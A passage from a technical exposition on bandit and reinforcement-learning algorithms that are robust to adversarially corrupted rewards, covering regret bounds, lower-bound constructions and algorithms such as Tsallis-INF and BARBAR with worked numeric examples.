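Σₜ cₜ(a) − Σₜ cₜ(aₜ).

Neither sum exceeds C∞ in absolute value, since C∞ adds up the largest change to any arm in each round. The two regrets therefore differ by at most 2C∞ for every comparison arm, and so do their maxima over arms. The factor 2 is necessary. Suppose two arms have equal clean means, and in every round the adversary raises one by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. A learner that always plays the lowered arm has clean regret zero and corrupted regret 0.2T, while C∞ is 0.1T.

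In other cases the two regrets differ by much less than 2C∞. If the adversary lowers every arm's reward by 0.3 in 500,000 of a million rounds, C∞ is 150,000 but the regrets are identical, because the changes cancel when arms are compared. Such shifts can still increase a learner's regret. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, simulated environments in which the gaps between arms stay fixed while the overall reward level moves up and down. UCB1 had almost linear regret there, as did Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far.

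Against a strong adversary the conversion is of little use, as the two-arm example with an algorithm for adversarial rewards showed.

### How the square root arises

Zimmert and Seldin's own algorithm, also called Tsallis-INF, has logarithmic regret on clean data and regret of order √(KT) when an adversary picks all the rewards, without knowing which case it is in. It works with losses, where the loss is 1 minus the reward, and keeps an estimate L̂(a) of each arm's total loss. Since the learner sees only the arm it played, it divides the observed loss by the probability of playing that arm, which makes the estimate correct on average. In round t it plays arm a with probability

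wₜ(a) = 4 / (ηₜ(L̂(a) − x))², where ηₜ = 2/√t,

and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. On clean data, an arm with gap Δ has fallen behind the best arm by about Δt after t rounds, so the algorithm plays it with probability of roughly 1/(Δ²t). Added up over T rounds, that is about log(T)/Δ² pulls, the same order as for UCB1. The algorithm never discards an arm for good, and an arm's probability rises again when its estimated losses improve relative to the others.

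The analysis starts from a bound that holds for any rewards, corrupted or not. Leaving out constants and lower-order terms, the corrupted regret R satisfies

R ≤ Σₜ Σ_{a≠a*} √(wₜ(a)/t),

where a* is the best clean arm and wₜ(a) now stands for the average probability. If the learner spreads its pulls evenly, the right-hand side is of order √(KT). It is much smaller if the learner mostly plays a*.

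Let P be the gap-weighted number of suboptimal pulls, P = Σₜ Σₐ Δ(a)·wₜ(a). Multiplying and dividing each term of the bound by √Δ(a) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

R ≤ √(U·P), where U is of order Σ_{a≠a*} log(T)/Δ(a).

U is the regret bound for clean data. P is simply the clean regret, because each pull of arm a adds Δ(a) to it. The conversion between the two regrets therefore gives a second inequality:

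P ≤ R + 2C∞.

Substituting this into the first yields R² ≤ U·(R + 2C∞), a quadratic inequality in R. Its solution is

R ≤ ½(U + √(U² + 8UC∞)) ≤ U + √(2UC∞).

The clean regret is then at most U + √(2UC∞) + 2C∞. Researchers call this a self-bounding argument because the regret appears on both sides of the inequality. Zimmert and Seldin use a slightly different version. They write R as (1 + λ)R − λR, bound R from above in the first term and from below in the second, and choose the λ that gives the smallest bound.

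With U = 100 and C∞ = 10,000, the corrupted regret is at most 100 + √2,000,000, or about 1,514. Converting this to a bound on clean regret adds 2C∞ = 20,000, for a total of about 21,514, of which the square-root term contributes only about 1,414. In general, √(2UC∞) is at most U/2 + C∞, so the clean regret is at most 1.5U + 3C∞, an ordinary additive bound.

A square-root bound on corrupted regret thus implies an additive bound on clean regret, but the converse fails. If we know only that the clean regret is at most U + C∞, the conversion gives no better than U + 3C∞ for the corrupted regret. According to Ito, the square-root bound was the first theoretical evidence that Hedge withstands corruption better than Follow-the-Leader, a much cruder algorithm that always picks the option with the best record so far.

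*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) replaces log T in the corruption term with the logarithm of (K − 1)T/(C∞·Σ 1/Δ(a)), which is smaller when C∞ is large. With ten arms, nine of them with gap 0.1, a million rounds and C∞ = 10,000, the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 2.3. This reduces the leading part of the corruption term by a factor of about 2.4, although the constants in the theorem offset much of the gain for these values.

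Both analyses assume that only one arm is best before corruption, because the argument cannot bound the number of pulls of a second arm with gap zero. Ito reports that another of his 2021 papers proves similar bounds without this assumption. The guarantees also hold only on average over the algorithm's random choices, so the regret in a single run may be higher.

### Why the adversary gets only a square root

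Ito's lower bound for regret in corrupted rewards uses an attack that makes the best arm look only slightly better than the others for a limited time. Suppose there are ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a corruption budget of C∞ = 10,000. For 100,000 rounds, the adversary lowers the best arm's mean until its lead is 0.01, which uses 0.09 × 100,000 = 9,000 units of the budget. Detecting a lead of 0.01 among ten arms takes on the order of 10/0.01² = 100,000 rounds, so the learner pulls wrong arms in a constant fraction of those rounds. Each wrong pull adds only 0.01 to the regret in corrupted rewards, for a total of order 1,000. In clean rewards, each wrong pull adds 0.1, so the regret is of order 10,000.

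An adversary that hides the gap makes the learner err more often, but each mistake adds less regret if regret is measured on the corrupted rewards. A budget of C∞ can hide a gap of Δ for about C∞/Δ rounds. The worst-case regret over that many rounds is of order √(K·C∞/Δ), which is Ito's lower bound for the corruption term in bandits. If regret is measured on the clean rewards, each mistake still adds the full gap, and no algorithm can avoid a term linear in the corruption.

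For Hedge, where the learner sees all K rewards, Ito's upper and lower bounds match up to a constant. For bandits, the 2021 lower bound lacks the logarithm that appears in the upper bound. Ito conjectured that the upper bound is tight.

### Markov decision processes

In an MDP, corrupted regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy in the sequence of corrupted MDPs it went through. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on this regret of order √T + C_P, where C_P is the total L1 corruption of the transitions. The bound does not depend on C_R, the corruption of the rewards. The earlier algorithm by Wei and colleagues has clean regret of order √T + C_P + C_R, and no algorithm can avoid the C_R term under clean regret.

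The two regrets differ by at most order C_P + C_R, up to factors of H, so the bound of Jin and colleagues implies one of the same form as Wei and colleagues'. Converting in the other direction gives a weaker bound. If the transitions never change but an adversary picks all the rewards, C_R can be proportional to T. Wei and colleagues' bound is then linear in T, while that of Jin and colleagues remains of order √T.

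False transitions are harder to handle because they distort the learner's reward estimates. To estimate the reward in a state it does not always reach, the learner divides the reward it observed by an upper bound u on the probability of reaching that state. If the adversary changes an episode's transitions by c, this probability can change by up to c, so the estimate can be off by up to c/u. This error is large for a rarely visited state, and the learner may wrongly avoid the state for a long time.

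A bonus of c/u for visiting the state would correct this, but the learner does not know c for any single episode. Jin and colleagues first assume it knows the total, C_P. They sort the episodes into groups with similar u. In each group, the first C_P/(2H) episodes get a bonus large enough for the worst possible corruption, 2H per episode, and the rest get none. The bonuses then cover the errors in total, although they may be wrong in any particular episode. A further construction achieves the √T + C_P rate when C_P is unknown.

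The drawback is that, ignoring constants and logarithms, each unit of transition corruption adds HS⁴A to the bound when C_P is known. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, that is ten billion. Regret can't exceed 10 per episode in this case, so even one unit of corruption makes the bound vacuous for runs shorter than about a billion episodes.

When the gaps are positive, Jin and colleagues also prove a bound of order U + √(U·C_R) + C_P, where U is again a bound for clean data that grows only with log²T. The bound grows with the square root of reward corruption C_R, as in bandits, and linearly with transition corruption C_P. The algorithm must know C_P to achieve this bound, because the construction that removes this requirement adds regret of order √T.

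If the transitions are unknown but never change, the corrupted regret can depend on C only through a square root. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) prove a bound of order U + √(UC), plus terms that do not involve the corruption, in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*. They define C as the largest change to any reward at each step, summed over steps and episodes, so the clean regret is again at most 2C higher. Their algorithm adjusts the action probabilities in each state separately, as policy-optimisation methods do in practice. It sees only the rewards along its own path, and in this setting U is H⁴S²A·log²(T)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between actions. The result assumes a unique best policy.

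The same algorithm has a second guarantee, which requires no gap and depends on how irregular the rewards are. One measure of irregularity, Q∞, is the sum of the squared distances of the rewards from a fixed baseline. If the clean rewards have no noise, Q∞ is at most C, since squaring a change of at most 1 cannot increase it. The regret from irregular rewards is then of order √(H³S²A·C), ignoring logarithms, even if several policies are nearly equally good. A separate term covers the regret from learning the transitions. Li and colleagues show that some of this regret is unavoidable, because any algorithm can have regret of order √(H²SAT) even when the rewards never change.

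### Linear bandits and the cost of small gaps

In a linear bandit, the smallest gap Δ can be a poor measure of how hard it is to learn the best action. Pulling a bad action a few times may give enough information about θ to distinguish two good actions that are nearly tied. The quantity c* measures the least regret a learner must incur to collect enough information to tell the best action from every other action. On clean data with finitely many actions, the best achievable regret over long runs is c*·log T, and c* can be far smaller than 1/Δ.

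Earlier algorithms of this kind had corrupted regret of order d·log(T)/Δ + √(C∞·d·log(T)/Δ). Since c* can replace 1/Δ in the first term, Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, ask whether the second term, which accounts for corruption, can be improved in the same way, perhaps to √(c*·C∞).

Their paper, from November 2026, proves that this is impossible in general. It constructs problems in which c* stays bounded while Δ is arbitrarily small, and in which every algorithm has corrupted regret of at least the order of min{√T, √(C∞/Δ)} once the budget and the number of rounds are large enough. Informative actions let an algorithm learn with little regret on clean data, but the adversary can hide a gap of Δ using only Δ of its budget per round. A budget of C∞ therefore lasts for C∞/Δ rounds, and the lower bound is the square root of that number.

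Their new algorithm comes close to this limit. With K actions, its corrupted regret is of order

c*·log(K)·log(T) + √(C∞·d·log K)·Δ^(−129/256) + M,

where M depends on the problem but not on T or C∞. The exponent is barely more than ½. At Δ = 0.001, the dependence on the gap exceeds that of the lower bound by less than 3%. The corruption term also no longer grows with T.

However, M is enormous: for d = 10 and K = 100, one of its components in the proof is above 10¹⁹. Taken at face value, the bound improves on the algorithm's own √T guarantee only after more than 10³⁷ rounds. The theorem therefore shows how the regret scales in the limit, but gives little information about any practical run. It also covers only corruption that changes θ itself, which means the corruption must be linear in the action.

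With infinitely many actions, whether the corruption term can be held to roughly √C∞ depends on the shape of the action set. Zhao and Tan call a problem sharp if each action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action. This is true of a polygon whose best point is a single corner, but not of a disc, where the gap shrinks with the square of the distance close to the best point on the edge. For sharp problems, they prove a corruption term of order √C∞·log C∞, with a coefficient that depends on the problem. They also construct a two-dimensional problem that is not sharp, where every algorithm has corrupted regret of at least the order of C∞^(2/3) when C∞ is about √T. With T = 100 million and C∞ = 10,000, C∞^(2/3) is about 460, while √C∞ is 100.

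## Why regret should grow by C and not be multiplied by it

When regret is measured on clean rewards, no learner can avoid a worst-case loss proportional to C, but a good learner can often keep its total loss close to that amount plus the regret it would have without corruption. Most papers therefore aim for an additive bound such as √T + C and treat a multiplicative bound such as C√T as improvable. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) writes the ideal as o(T) + O(C), where the first term grows more slowly than T and stays close to the best rate on clean data.

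### No learner can escape a loss of order C

Suppose arm 1 always pays ½. Arm 2 always pays 1 in world A and always pays 0 in world B, and the learner does not know which world it is in. For the first 2C rounds, the adversary makes arm 2 show ½. This uses half a unit of corruption per round in either world, or C in total. The learner sees ½ whichever arm it pulls during these rounds, so it behaves identically in both worlds.

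Let n be the average number of times the learner pulls arm 2 in the first 2C rounds. In world A, each of the other 2C − n pulls loses ½. In world B, each of the n pulls loses ½. Hence

regret in A + regret in B ≥ ½(2C − n) + ½n = C,

and in at least one world the regret is C/2 or more. A learner that sticks to arm 1 loses nothing in world B and C in world A. A learner that flips a fair coin loses C/2 in both.

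The argument holds for every learner, including one that randomises and knows both C and the adversary's plan, and it needs only a weak adversary. Lykouris and colleagues sketched an argument of this kind in 2018. Gupta and colleagues gave a version in which the arms give rewards of 0 and 1, and the adversary swaps these rewards whenever a fair coin comes up heads. The √T guarantees of algorithms for adversarial rewards do not contradict the argument, because they apply to corrupted regret.

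With K arms, a strong adversary can force regret of order KC. Wang and colleagues prove this with one arm that gives a small reward ε while all the others give 0. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the adversary changes the ε to 0, which it can do C/ε times. With ten arms, ε = 0.1 and C = 100, it can hide the reward for 1,000 pulls. After 5,000 rounds, at least five arms have had no more than 1,000 pulls each, and the good arm may be any of these. If it is one of them, the learner has seen only zeros and has lost 0.1 in at least 4,000 rounds, for a regret of at least 400, or 4C.

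This total does not depend on the gap. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can hide the good arm ten times as long, but each wrong pull loses a tenth as much, so the regret is again 400.

### Order C is enough when the learner knows C

If the adversary changes an arm's observed rewards by at most C in total, it moves the average of n of them by at most C/n. A learner that knows C can therefore widen each confidence interval to

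μ̂ ± (r(n) + C/n), where r(n) = √(2 log T / n) as before.

This interval contains the true mean whenever the ordinary interval would have contained it on clean rewards. It also works against a strong adversary, because only changes to rewards the learner observed can affect the average.

An optimistic learner plays the arm with the highest upper limit. By the same reasoning as for UCB1, the gap of that arm is at most 2r(n) + 2C/n, so the learner can lose no more than this on its next pull. Over N pulls of one arm, the terms C/1 + C/2 + … + C/N add up to about C·log N. Corruption thus adds at most about 2C·log T per arm, and adding up over all K arms gives regret of order

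√(KT log T) + KC log T.

Counting pulls instead removes the second logarithm. The learner stops playing an arm with gap Δ once 2r(n) + 2C/n falls below Δ, which happens after at most about 32 log(T)/Δ² + 4C/Δ pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm's total regret is at most about 32 log(T)/Δ + 4C. The gap cancels in the corruption term, as it did in the lower bound.

Lykouris and colleagues analysed elimination with these wider intervals in 2018. The regret bound in their theorem includes C/Δ for each arm, but they remark near the end of the paper that C alone would suffice. Wang and colleagues proved this in 2024. They also obtained a regret bound of √(KT log T) + KC by having the learner stop eliminating arms once the remaining ones are so close together that playing any of them to the end adds little regret.

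In the earlier example with means 0.6 and 0.5, an attack of 266 units made the elimination rule discard the better arm, and the regret was nearly 100,000. Suppose the learner knows that C = 266. After 443 pulls of each arm, the averages still differ by 0.5, but the rule now requires a difference of 2 × (0.25 + 266/443), or about 1.7, so it keeps the better arm. The adversary then has no budget left, clean rewards gradually correct the average, and the learner discards the worse arm after pulling it about 24,400 times. Its regret is about 2,440, compared with 1,100 for the ordinary rule on clean data.

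The wider intervals also slow the learner down when nobody attacks. With C set to 266 and no corruption, it needs about 20,300 pulls of each arm, for a regret of 2,030. Lykouris and colleagues say the method's drawback is that preparing for corruption increases regret even if none occurs.

For two arms and a known budget, the lower and upper bounds agree up to constants and a factor of √log T in the first term. The lower bound is a sum because its two terms come from different problems. Arms with tiny gaps force a regret of order √T, and hidden rewards force one of order C. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so some problem always forces a regret of order √T + C, but no problem forces the product of the two terms. The elimination rule lost more than 370 per unit of corruption in the two-arm example because its intervals were too narrow, and a better learner avoids almost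 all of that loss.

### Four bounds over a million rounds

Wei and colleagues list algorithms for linear bandits and finite MDPs whose regret bounds take different forms. The table below evaluates four of these forms at T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and all other factors. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, so a bound above a million is vacuous.

| Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
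|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| √((1+C)T) | 3,317 | 10,050 | 31,639 | 100,005 |
| √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1,001,000 (vacuous) | 100,001,000 (vacuous) |
| (1+C)√T | 11,000 | 101,000 | 1,001,000 (vacuous) | 10,001,000 (vacuous) |

With a bound of (1+C)√T, each false reward adds √T, as much as learning the whole problem from clean data. With √T + C², the first few false rewards add little, but the thousandth adds about 2,000. Bogunovic and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for an unknown budget, which has this second form, becomes trivial once C is of order √T.

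The bound √((1+C)T) is never vacuous for C below T, because √(CT) is the geometric mean of C and T and so lies between them. But the bound is also above C, and far above it when C is much smaller than T. At T = 10^6, the first unit of corruption raises the bound from 1,000 to 1,414. Wei and colleagues mention two other bounds that stay meaningful up to C = T. The first, √T + C^(1/3)·T^(2/3), is already about 22,500 at C = 10. The second, (1+C)^(1/4)·T^(3/4), is about 31,600 even with no corruption, which is about thirty times the √T rate.

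The additive bound is the smallest in every column. At C = 10,000, where 1% of the rewards may be entirely false, it still limits the average loss to about 0.011 per round.

### Corruption up to about √T

As long as C is below √T, the additive bound is at most twice the clean one. A platform that shows a million ads could receive a thousand fake responses, and its worst-case regret bound would at most double. This is what papers mean when they say an algorithm tolerates corruption up to √T.

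The threshold grows with T, but more slowly, so the percentage of false rewards the learner can tolerate falls as the run gets longer. The learner can tolerate 1,000 false rewards over a million rounds, or 0.1%, and 10,000 over 100 million rounds, or 0.01%.

A factor multiplying C lowers the threshold at which the corruption term overtakes the clean term. If the bound is √(KT) + KC, the form in which Gupta and colleagues state their result, the threshold is C = √(T/K), or 100 with 100 arms and a million rounds. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, have since removed the factor of K from the corruption term against a weak adversary, without needing to know C. Ignoring logarithms, this raises the threshold to √(KT), or 10,000 in the same example.

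### When clean regret is only logarithmic

The comparison with √T makes the additive bound look too favorable when gaps are large. A learner's regret on clean data is then much lower than √T, so only a negligible amount of corruption is harmless. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, log(T)/Δ is about 138. A corruption budget of 138 doubles the bound log(T)/Δ + C, and at C = 1,000 nearly nine-tenths of the bound comes from corruption.

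Additivity still matters there because, if C multiplied the clean rate, the bound at C = 1,000 would be 138,000, more than the 100,000 a learner loses by playing the worse arm in every round. Algorithms for adversarial rewards already reach √(KT) + C∞, so most work on multi-armed bandits aims for log(T)/Δ with only C added, as Chen and colleagues point out.

Lykouris and colleagues proved in 2018 that logarithmic regret on clean problems leaves a learner open to regret linear in C, even when regret is measured on the corrupted rewards. The theorem applies to any learner whose regret on every clean two-arm problem is at most c·log(T)/Δ for some constant c. Given any two powers of T smaller than T, there is a budget C between them and an attack within that budget that causes regret of order C with constant probability.

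The proof looks for a stretch of time in which the learner has almost stopped exploring.

1. On clean data with means ½ − Δ for arm 1 and ½ for arm 2, the learner pulls arm 1 only about log(T)/Δ² times, since each pull loses Δ.
2. Divide the run into stretches from round C to round 3C, each twice as long as everything before it. There are about log T of these, so in at least one of them the learner pulls arm 1 only a constant number of times on average.
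3. Now let arm 1 be the better arm, with mean ½ + Δ. The adversary makes it look like an arm with mean ½ − Δ until round C and then stops.
4. From round C the rewards are clean, but the learner sees so few of them from arm 1 that, with constant probability, it notices nothing before round 3C.

With Δ = 1/6 and C = 1,000, arm 2 has higher corrupted rewards than arm 1 in the first 1,000 rounds, so the learner may gain up to about 167 relative to arm 1. It then loses 1/6 per round for 2,000 rounds, or about 333 in total. The net loss is about 167, and later rounds can recover no more than about log T of it.

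This is consistent with the square-root guarantee for Tsallis-INF, because that guarantee bounds the average regret over runs. In some runs the learner gains from the false ranking early on and then discovers arm 1 in time, and these gains can offset losses of order C in other runs. For this reason, Lykouris and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with high probability.

The "constant probability" in the theorem can be tiny. With c = 1 and Δ = 1/6, the proof's guaranteed minimum is below 10⁻²⁴. The theorem shows how the loss scales in bad runs but gives no useful estimate of how often they occur. A companion result covers clean regret up to almost log²(T)/Δ, with a slightly weaker conclusion. Gupta and colleagues observe that neither theorem covers a learner whose clean regret grows with a higher power of log T. This does not help the learner when regret is measured on clean rewards, because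 the two-world argument assumes nothing about its performance on clean data.

### Large factors in front of C

"Additive" describes how a bound depends on T and C, and the other factors can easily matter more. In 2021 Wei and colleagues gave two guarantees for linear bandits with changing action sets. The additive one is d^4.5·√T + d⁴·C∞. The other is d√T plus the root-mean-square measure, which makes it multiplicative in the worst case. Suppose d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and the adversary changes 100 rounds by 1. The multiplicative bound is about 20,000, while the additive bound is above 31 million. The additive bound is vacuous until T passes a billion, because its first term alone exceeds T.

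Better algorithms can remove such factors. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound of d√T + dC when the budget is known, which is about 11,000 in the same example. The remaining factor of d on C cannot be removed against a strong adversary.

For finite MDPs with a known corruption budget C, Wei and colleagues use an algorithm with regret of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAC, ignoring logarithms and powers of H. With 100 states and 10 actions, each unit of corruption adds 1,000 to the bound. Over a million episodes, a multiplicative bound of C√T would add the same amount per unit, and the additive bound becomes vacuous at C ≈ 870. The additive form has an advantage only in longer runs. Over 100 million episodes, each unit still adds 1,000, compared with 10,000 under C√T.

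Some of these factors reflect unavoidable damage. The KC lower bound shows this for the number of arms, and *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) extends the idea to MDPs by constructing one that acts as a separate bandit problem at each of its H steps. Other factors depend on the adversary. If the learner draws arms at random, each arm's average receives only its share of a weak adversary's corruption. Gupta and colleagues use this to remove the K when C is known. Their learner works in blocks and gives the extra pulls to the arm that is currently ahead. The blocks are long enough that even if the adversary used its whole budget in one of them, it would barely move any average.

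A factor that grows with T is a different matter, because it makes the bound multiplicative whatever its authors call it. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, combine corruption with heavy-tailed noise. They assume that the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, and describe their bound as additive. For noise of constant size it is

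d·T^(1/(1+ε)) + d·T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε)))·C.

At ε = 1, where the variance is finite, C is not multiplied by a power of T, and the bound is d√T + dC. At ε = ½, C is multiplied by d·T^(1/6), so over a million rounds each unit of corruption adds ten times as much to the bound as it does with finite variance.

### A fixed share of false rewards

If the adversary can falsify a constant share η of all rewards, then C = ηT and every bound in the table is at least linear in T. No algorithm can avoid linear regret in this case, because the two-world argument gives a lower bound of ηT/2. The average regret per round therefore stays at or above η/2, however long the learner runs.

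Gupta and colleagues consider the milder case in which each round is corrupted independently with probability η. This corruption can shift each arm's mean by up to η, so two arms whose means differ by less than 2η can look identical however long the learner plays. The learner may therefore settle permanently on the wrong arm, but only on one whose mean is within 2η of the best. If 1% of an advertiser's traffic consists of bots, the lasting loss is at most about two clicks per hundred page views.

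The form of the bound matters even when corruption grows linearly with T, so that C = ηT. With η = 1%, a regret bound of √T + C allows an average regret of about 0.01 per round for large T, while a bound of √(CT) = √η·T allows 0.1.

### What the learner must know and compute

The upper bound assumed that the learner knows C. Overestimating C widens the intervals but keeps them valid, while underestimating it can bring back the original failure. The assumption is demanding because fraudsters don't disclose their budgets, yet Di and Gu still make it in their 2026 work on strong adversaries.

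The assumption that the learner knows C matters against a strong adversary. Liu and colleagues recount that no algorithm without this knowledge can have a bound of the form √T + C for all values of C at once. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for its setting. The case against multiplying by C, or squaring it, is therefore weaker when the adversary is strong and C is unknown, because a term such as C² may reflect damage that the adversary can really do. Against a weak adversary, algorithms that are not told C can have additive regret.

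Computation has been the other obstacle. In 2021 Chen and colleagues proved a bound of √T + C², the first for finite MDPs in which C does not multiply √T. Their algorithm treats every policy as an arm. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, too many for the algorithm to be run. Later that year Wei and colleagues improved the bound to √T + C against a weak adversary, with an efficient algorithm that does not need to know C.

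For linear bandits with changing action sets, the additive algorithm of Wei and colleagues was impractical because, according to He and colleagues, it has to maximise over a non-convex set defined as the intersection of exponentially many others. In 2021, practical algorithms therefore had only multiplicative guarantees. He and colleagues removed this trade-off in 2022 by weighting the regression that LinUCB already uses. Their algorithm needs about as much computation per round as LinUCB, but its additive bound requires the learner to know C.

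## Multi-armed bandits: from a multiplicative to an additive bound

Widening every confidence interval by C/n protects a learner that knows C. Two algorithms for multi-armed bandits work without knowing C if the adversary is weak, so C in this section is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward (C∞ in the earlier notation). In 2018, Lykouris and colleagues ran many copies of arm elimination in parallel and obtained a bound in which C multiplies the clean rate. A year later, Gupta and colleagues stopped eliminating arms and obtained a bound in which C appears only in an added term.

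### A slow copy next to a fast one

Suppose first that the learner knows C but wants to avoid the extra regret that wide confidence intervals cause when nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues then run two copies of the elimination rule, each with its own averages and list of surviving arms. In each round the learner picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The chosen copy pulls its next arm and records the reward, while the other copy does not change.

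A weak adversary fixes the round's corruption before the learner draws the copy. Each unit of corruption therefore enters the slow copy's averages with probability at most 1/C, so the slow copy receives at most about one unit on average from the whole budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives no more than ln(1/δ) + 3 units. For δ = 1% that is 7.6 units, whatever C is. The proof uses a concentration inequality for dependent variables, because the adversary can base later corruption on which copy ran earlier. To absorb this corruption, the slow copy widens its intervals by a term of order log(T)/n instead of C/n.

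The fast copy uses nearly the ordinary intervals and may well discard the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues therefore make the fast copy drop any arm that the slow copy eliminates. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that has survived in the slow copy.

In the earlier example with means 0.6 and 0.5, now run for 100 million rounds, about 354 units of corruption make the ordinary elimination rule discard the better arm, and its regret is then close to 10 million. With C = 354, the same attack makes the fast copy discard the better arm within about 1,200 rounds, but the slow copy runs only three or four times in that period and receives clean rewards afterward. The slow copy needs about 15,500 pulls of each arm to discard the worse one, which takes about 11 million rounds because it runs once in 354 rounds. The fast copy plays the worse arm until then, for a regret of about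 1.1 million, a ninth of the regret without a slow copy. In a run of one million rounds, however, the slow copy would not have time to discard the worse arm.

A strong adversary gets around this defence because it sees which arm is pulled. Once the fast copy has discarded the best arm, every later pull of that arm comes from the slow copy. The adversary can corrupt only those rewards and so spend its whole budget distorting the slow copy's averages.

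### One layer for every possible budget

If the learner does not know C, it can use the multi-layer elimination race to handle all values at once. The algorithm runs about log₂ T copies of an elimination procedure, called layers, and selects layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ in each round. A million rounds need about 20 layers. If C = 1,000, layer 5 receives about 31 units of corruption, and layer 10, which runs once in 1,024 rounds on average, receives about one. Layer 10 and all slower layers are reliable. The learner does not have to know which layers are reliable, because an arm eliminated in any layer is also removed from all faster layers. The fast layers narrow to one arm early, and the slower layers later confirm or correct that choice.

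With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ_{a≠a*} [KC·log(KT/δ) + log T]·log(KT/δ) / Δ(a),

or KC·Σ 1/Δ(a) without the logarithms, once there is any corruption. For each arm a, it is enough to count the corruption of a itself or of the best arm a*, whichever is larger.

C multiplies 1/Δ here because the reliable layer runs only about once in C rounds. To eliminate an arm with gap Δ, that layer must pull it about log(T)/Δ² times, and the faster layers run about C times as often in the meantime. If they have wrongly settled on this arm, they pull it about C·log(T)/Δ² times and lose Δ each time, for a total regret of about C·log(T)/Δ. The factor K arises because the reliable layer still rotates among up to K arms, so only one in K of its runs may go to this arm, while the faster layers may be playing nothing else.

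When the learner knows C and widens its intervals, the gap cancels in the corruption term. Lykouris and colleagues note that this improvement does not carry over to the race, since hardly any corruption reaches the reliable layer and C affects the bound only through the waiting time. The learner keeps losing reward during this wait even if the adversary stopped long ago.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), shortens the wait. It works in epochs and carries over only an estimated gap Δ̂(a) for each arm, which starts at 1. Epoch m goes as follows.

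1. The learner plans n(a) = λ/Δ̂(a)² pulls of each arm, where λ is a constant times a logarithm. The length N of the epoch is the sum of these numbers.
2. In each of the N rounds, it draws arm a with probability n(a)/N.
3. At the end it computes r(a), the total observed reward of arm a divided by n(a).
4. It takes the largest value of r(a) − Δ̂(a)/16 as a cautious estimate r* of the best mean, and sets the new estimated gap to r* − r(a) or 2^−m, whichever is larger.

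An arm with an estimated gap of ½ gets 4λ pulls, and one with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets 100λ. These are roughly the numbers needed to measure each mean to within a fixed fraction of its gap. Even an arm that looks very bad gets about λ pulls per epoch, so the learner can correct a mistaken estimate. The lower limit of 2^−m on the estimated gap limits every arm to λ·4^m pulls in the next epoch. The arm that looks best always gets exactly that many, so each epoch is about four times as long as the last.

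With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

KC + Σ_{a≠a*} log(T)·log(K·log(T)/δ) / Δ(a).

Suppose there are ten arms, nine of them with gap 0.1, and let C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000. Without constants and logarithms, the bound for the race is 10 × 1,000 × 90 = 900,000. The largest possible regret is 100,000, since no pull loses more than 0.1. Part of the excess arises because the bound counts the same waiting time nine times, although the learner pulls one arm per round. Counting it once gives KC/Δ = 100,000, which is still vacuous. The bound for BARBAR has a corruption term KC of 10,000 and a clean term of 90.

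At this scale, two logarithmic factors of about 14 and 16 raise the clean term from 90 to about 20,000. The constants have an even larger effect. Gupta and colleagues set λ = 1024·ln(8K·log₂(T)/δ), which is about 12,000 for δ = 1%. The first epoch then takes more than 120,000 rounds, and the lower limit on the estimated gaps keeps BARBAR from detecting a gap of 0.1 during the first four epochs, which take about ten million rounds in all. If run exactly as printed for a million rounds, BARBAR would pull all ten arms equally often and incur regret of about 90,000.

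### Why old corruption fades

BARBAR's random draws protect each arm in the same way as the random choice of copy protects the slow copy. Write C_m for the corruption in epoch m and N_m for the epoch's length. An arm that the learner draws with probability n(a)/N_m meets about that share of C_m. Dividing by n(a) to get the average leaves a shift of about C_m/N_m, which is the same for an arm with few pulls as for one with many. Allowing for chance, Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm in every epoch satisfies

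|r(a) − μ(a)| ≤ 2C_m/N_m + Δ̂(a)/16.

Here Δ̂(a) is the estimated gap at the start of the epoch. Corruption from earlier epochs can affect the new estimates only through this last term, and it shrinks each time it passes through. In the proof, corruption from epoch s has a weight of only 8^−(m−s) in epoch m. The total that still matters is

ρ_m = Σ_{s≤m} 2C_s / (8^(m−s)·N_s),

and the new estimated gap lies between Δ/2 − 3ρ_m − ¾·2^−m and 2(Δ + ρ_m + 2^−m). The most pulls an arm can get grows by a factor of 4 per epoch, while the weight of old corruption falls by a factor of 8. The damage that one epoch's corruption can do therefore halves with every further epoch, and its sum stays bounded however long the run is.

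As long as ρ is below Δ/32, the estimated gap is either correct up to a constant factor or equal to the lower limit. In each epoch, the arm then gets at most order λ/Δ² pulls and adds order λ/Δ to the regret. The clean term has two logarithms because there are at most log₂ T epochs and λ contains another logarithm.

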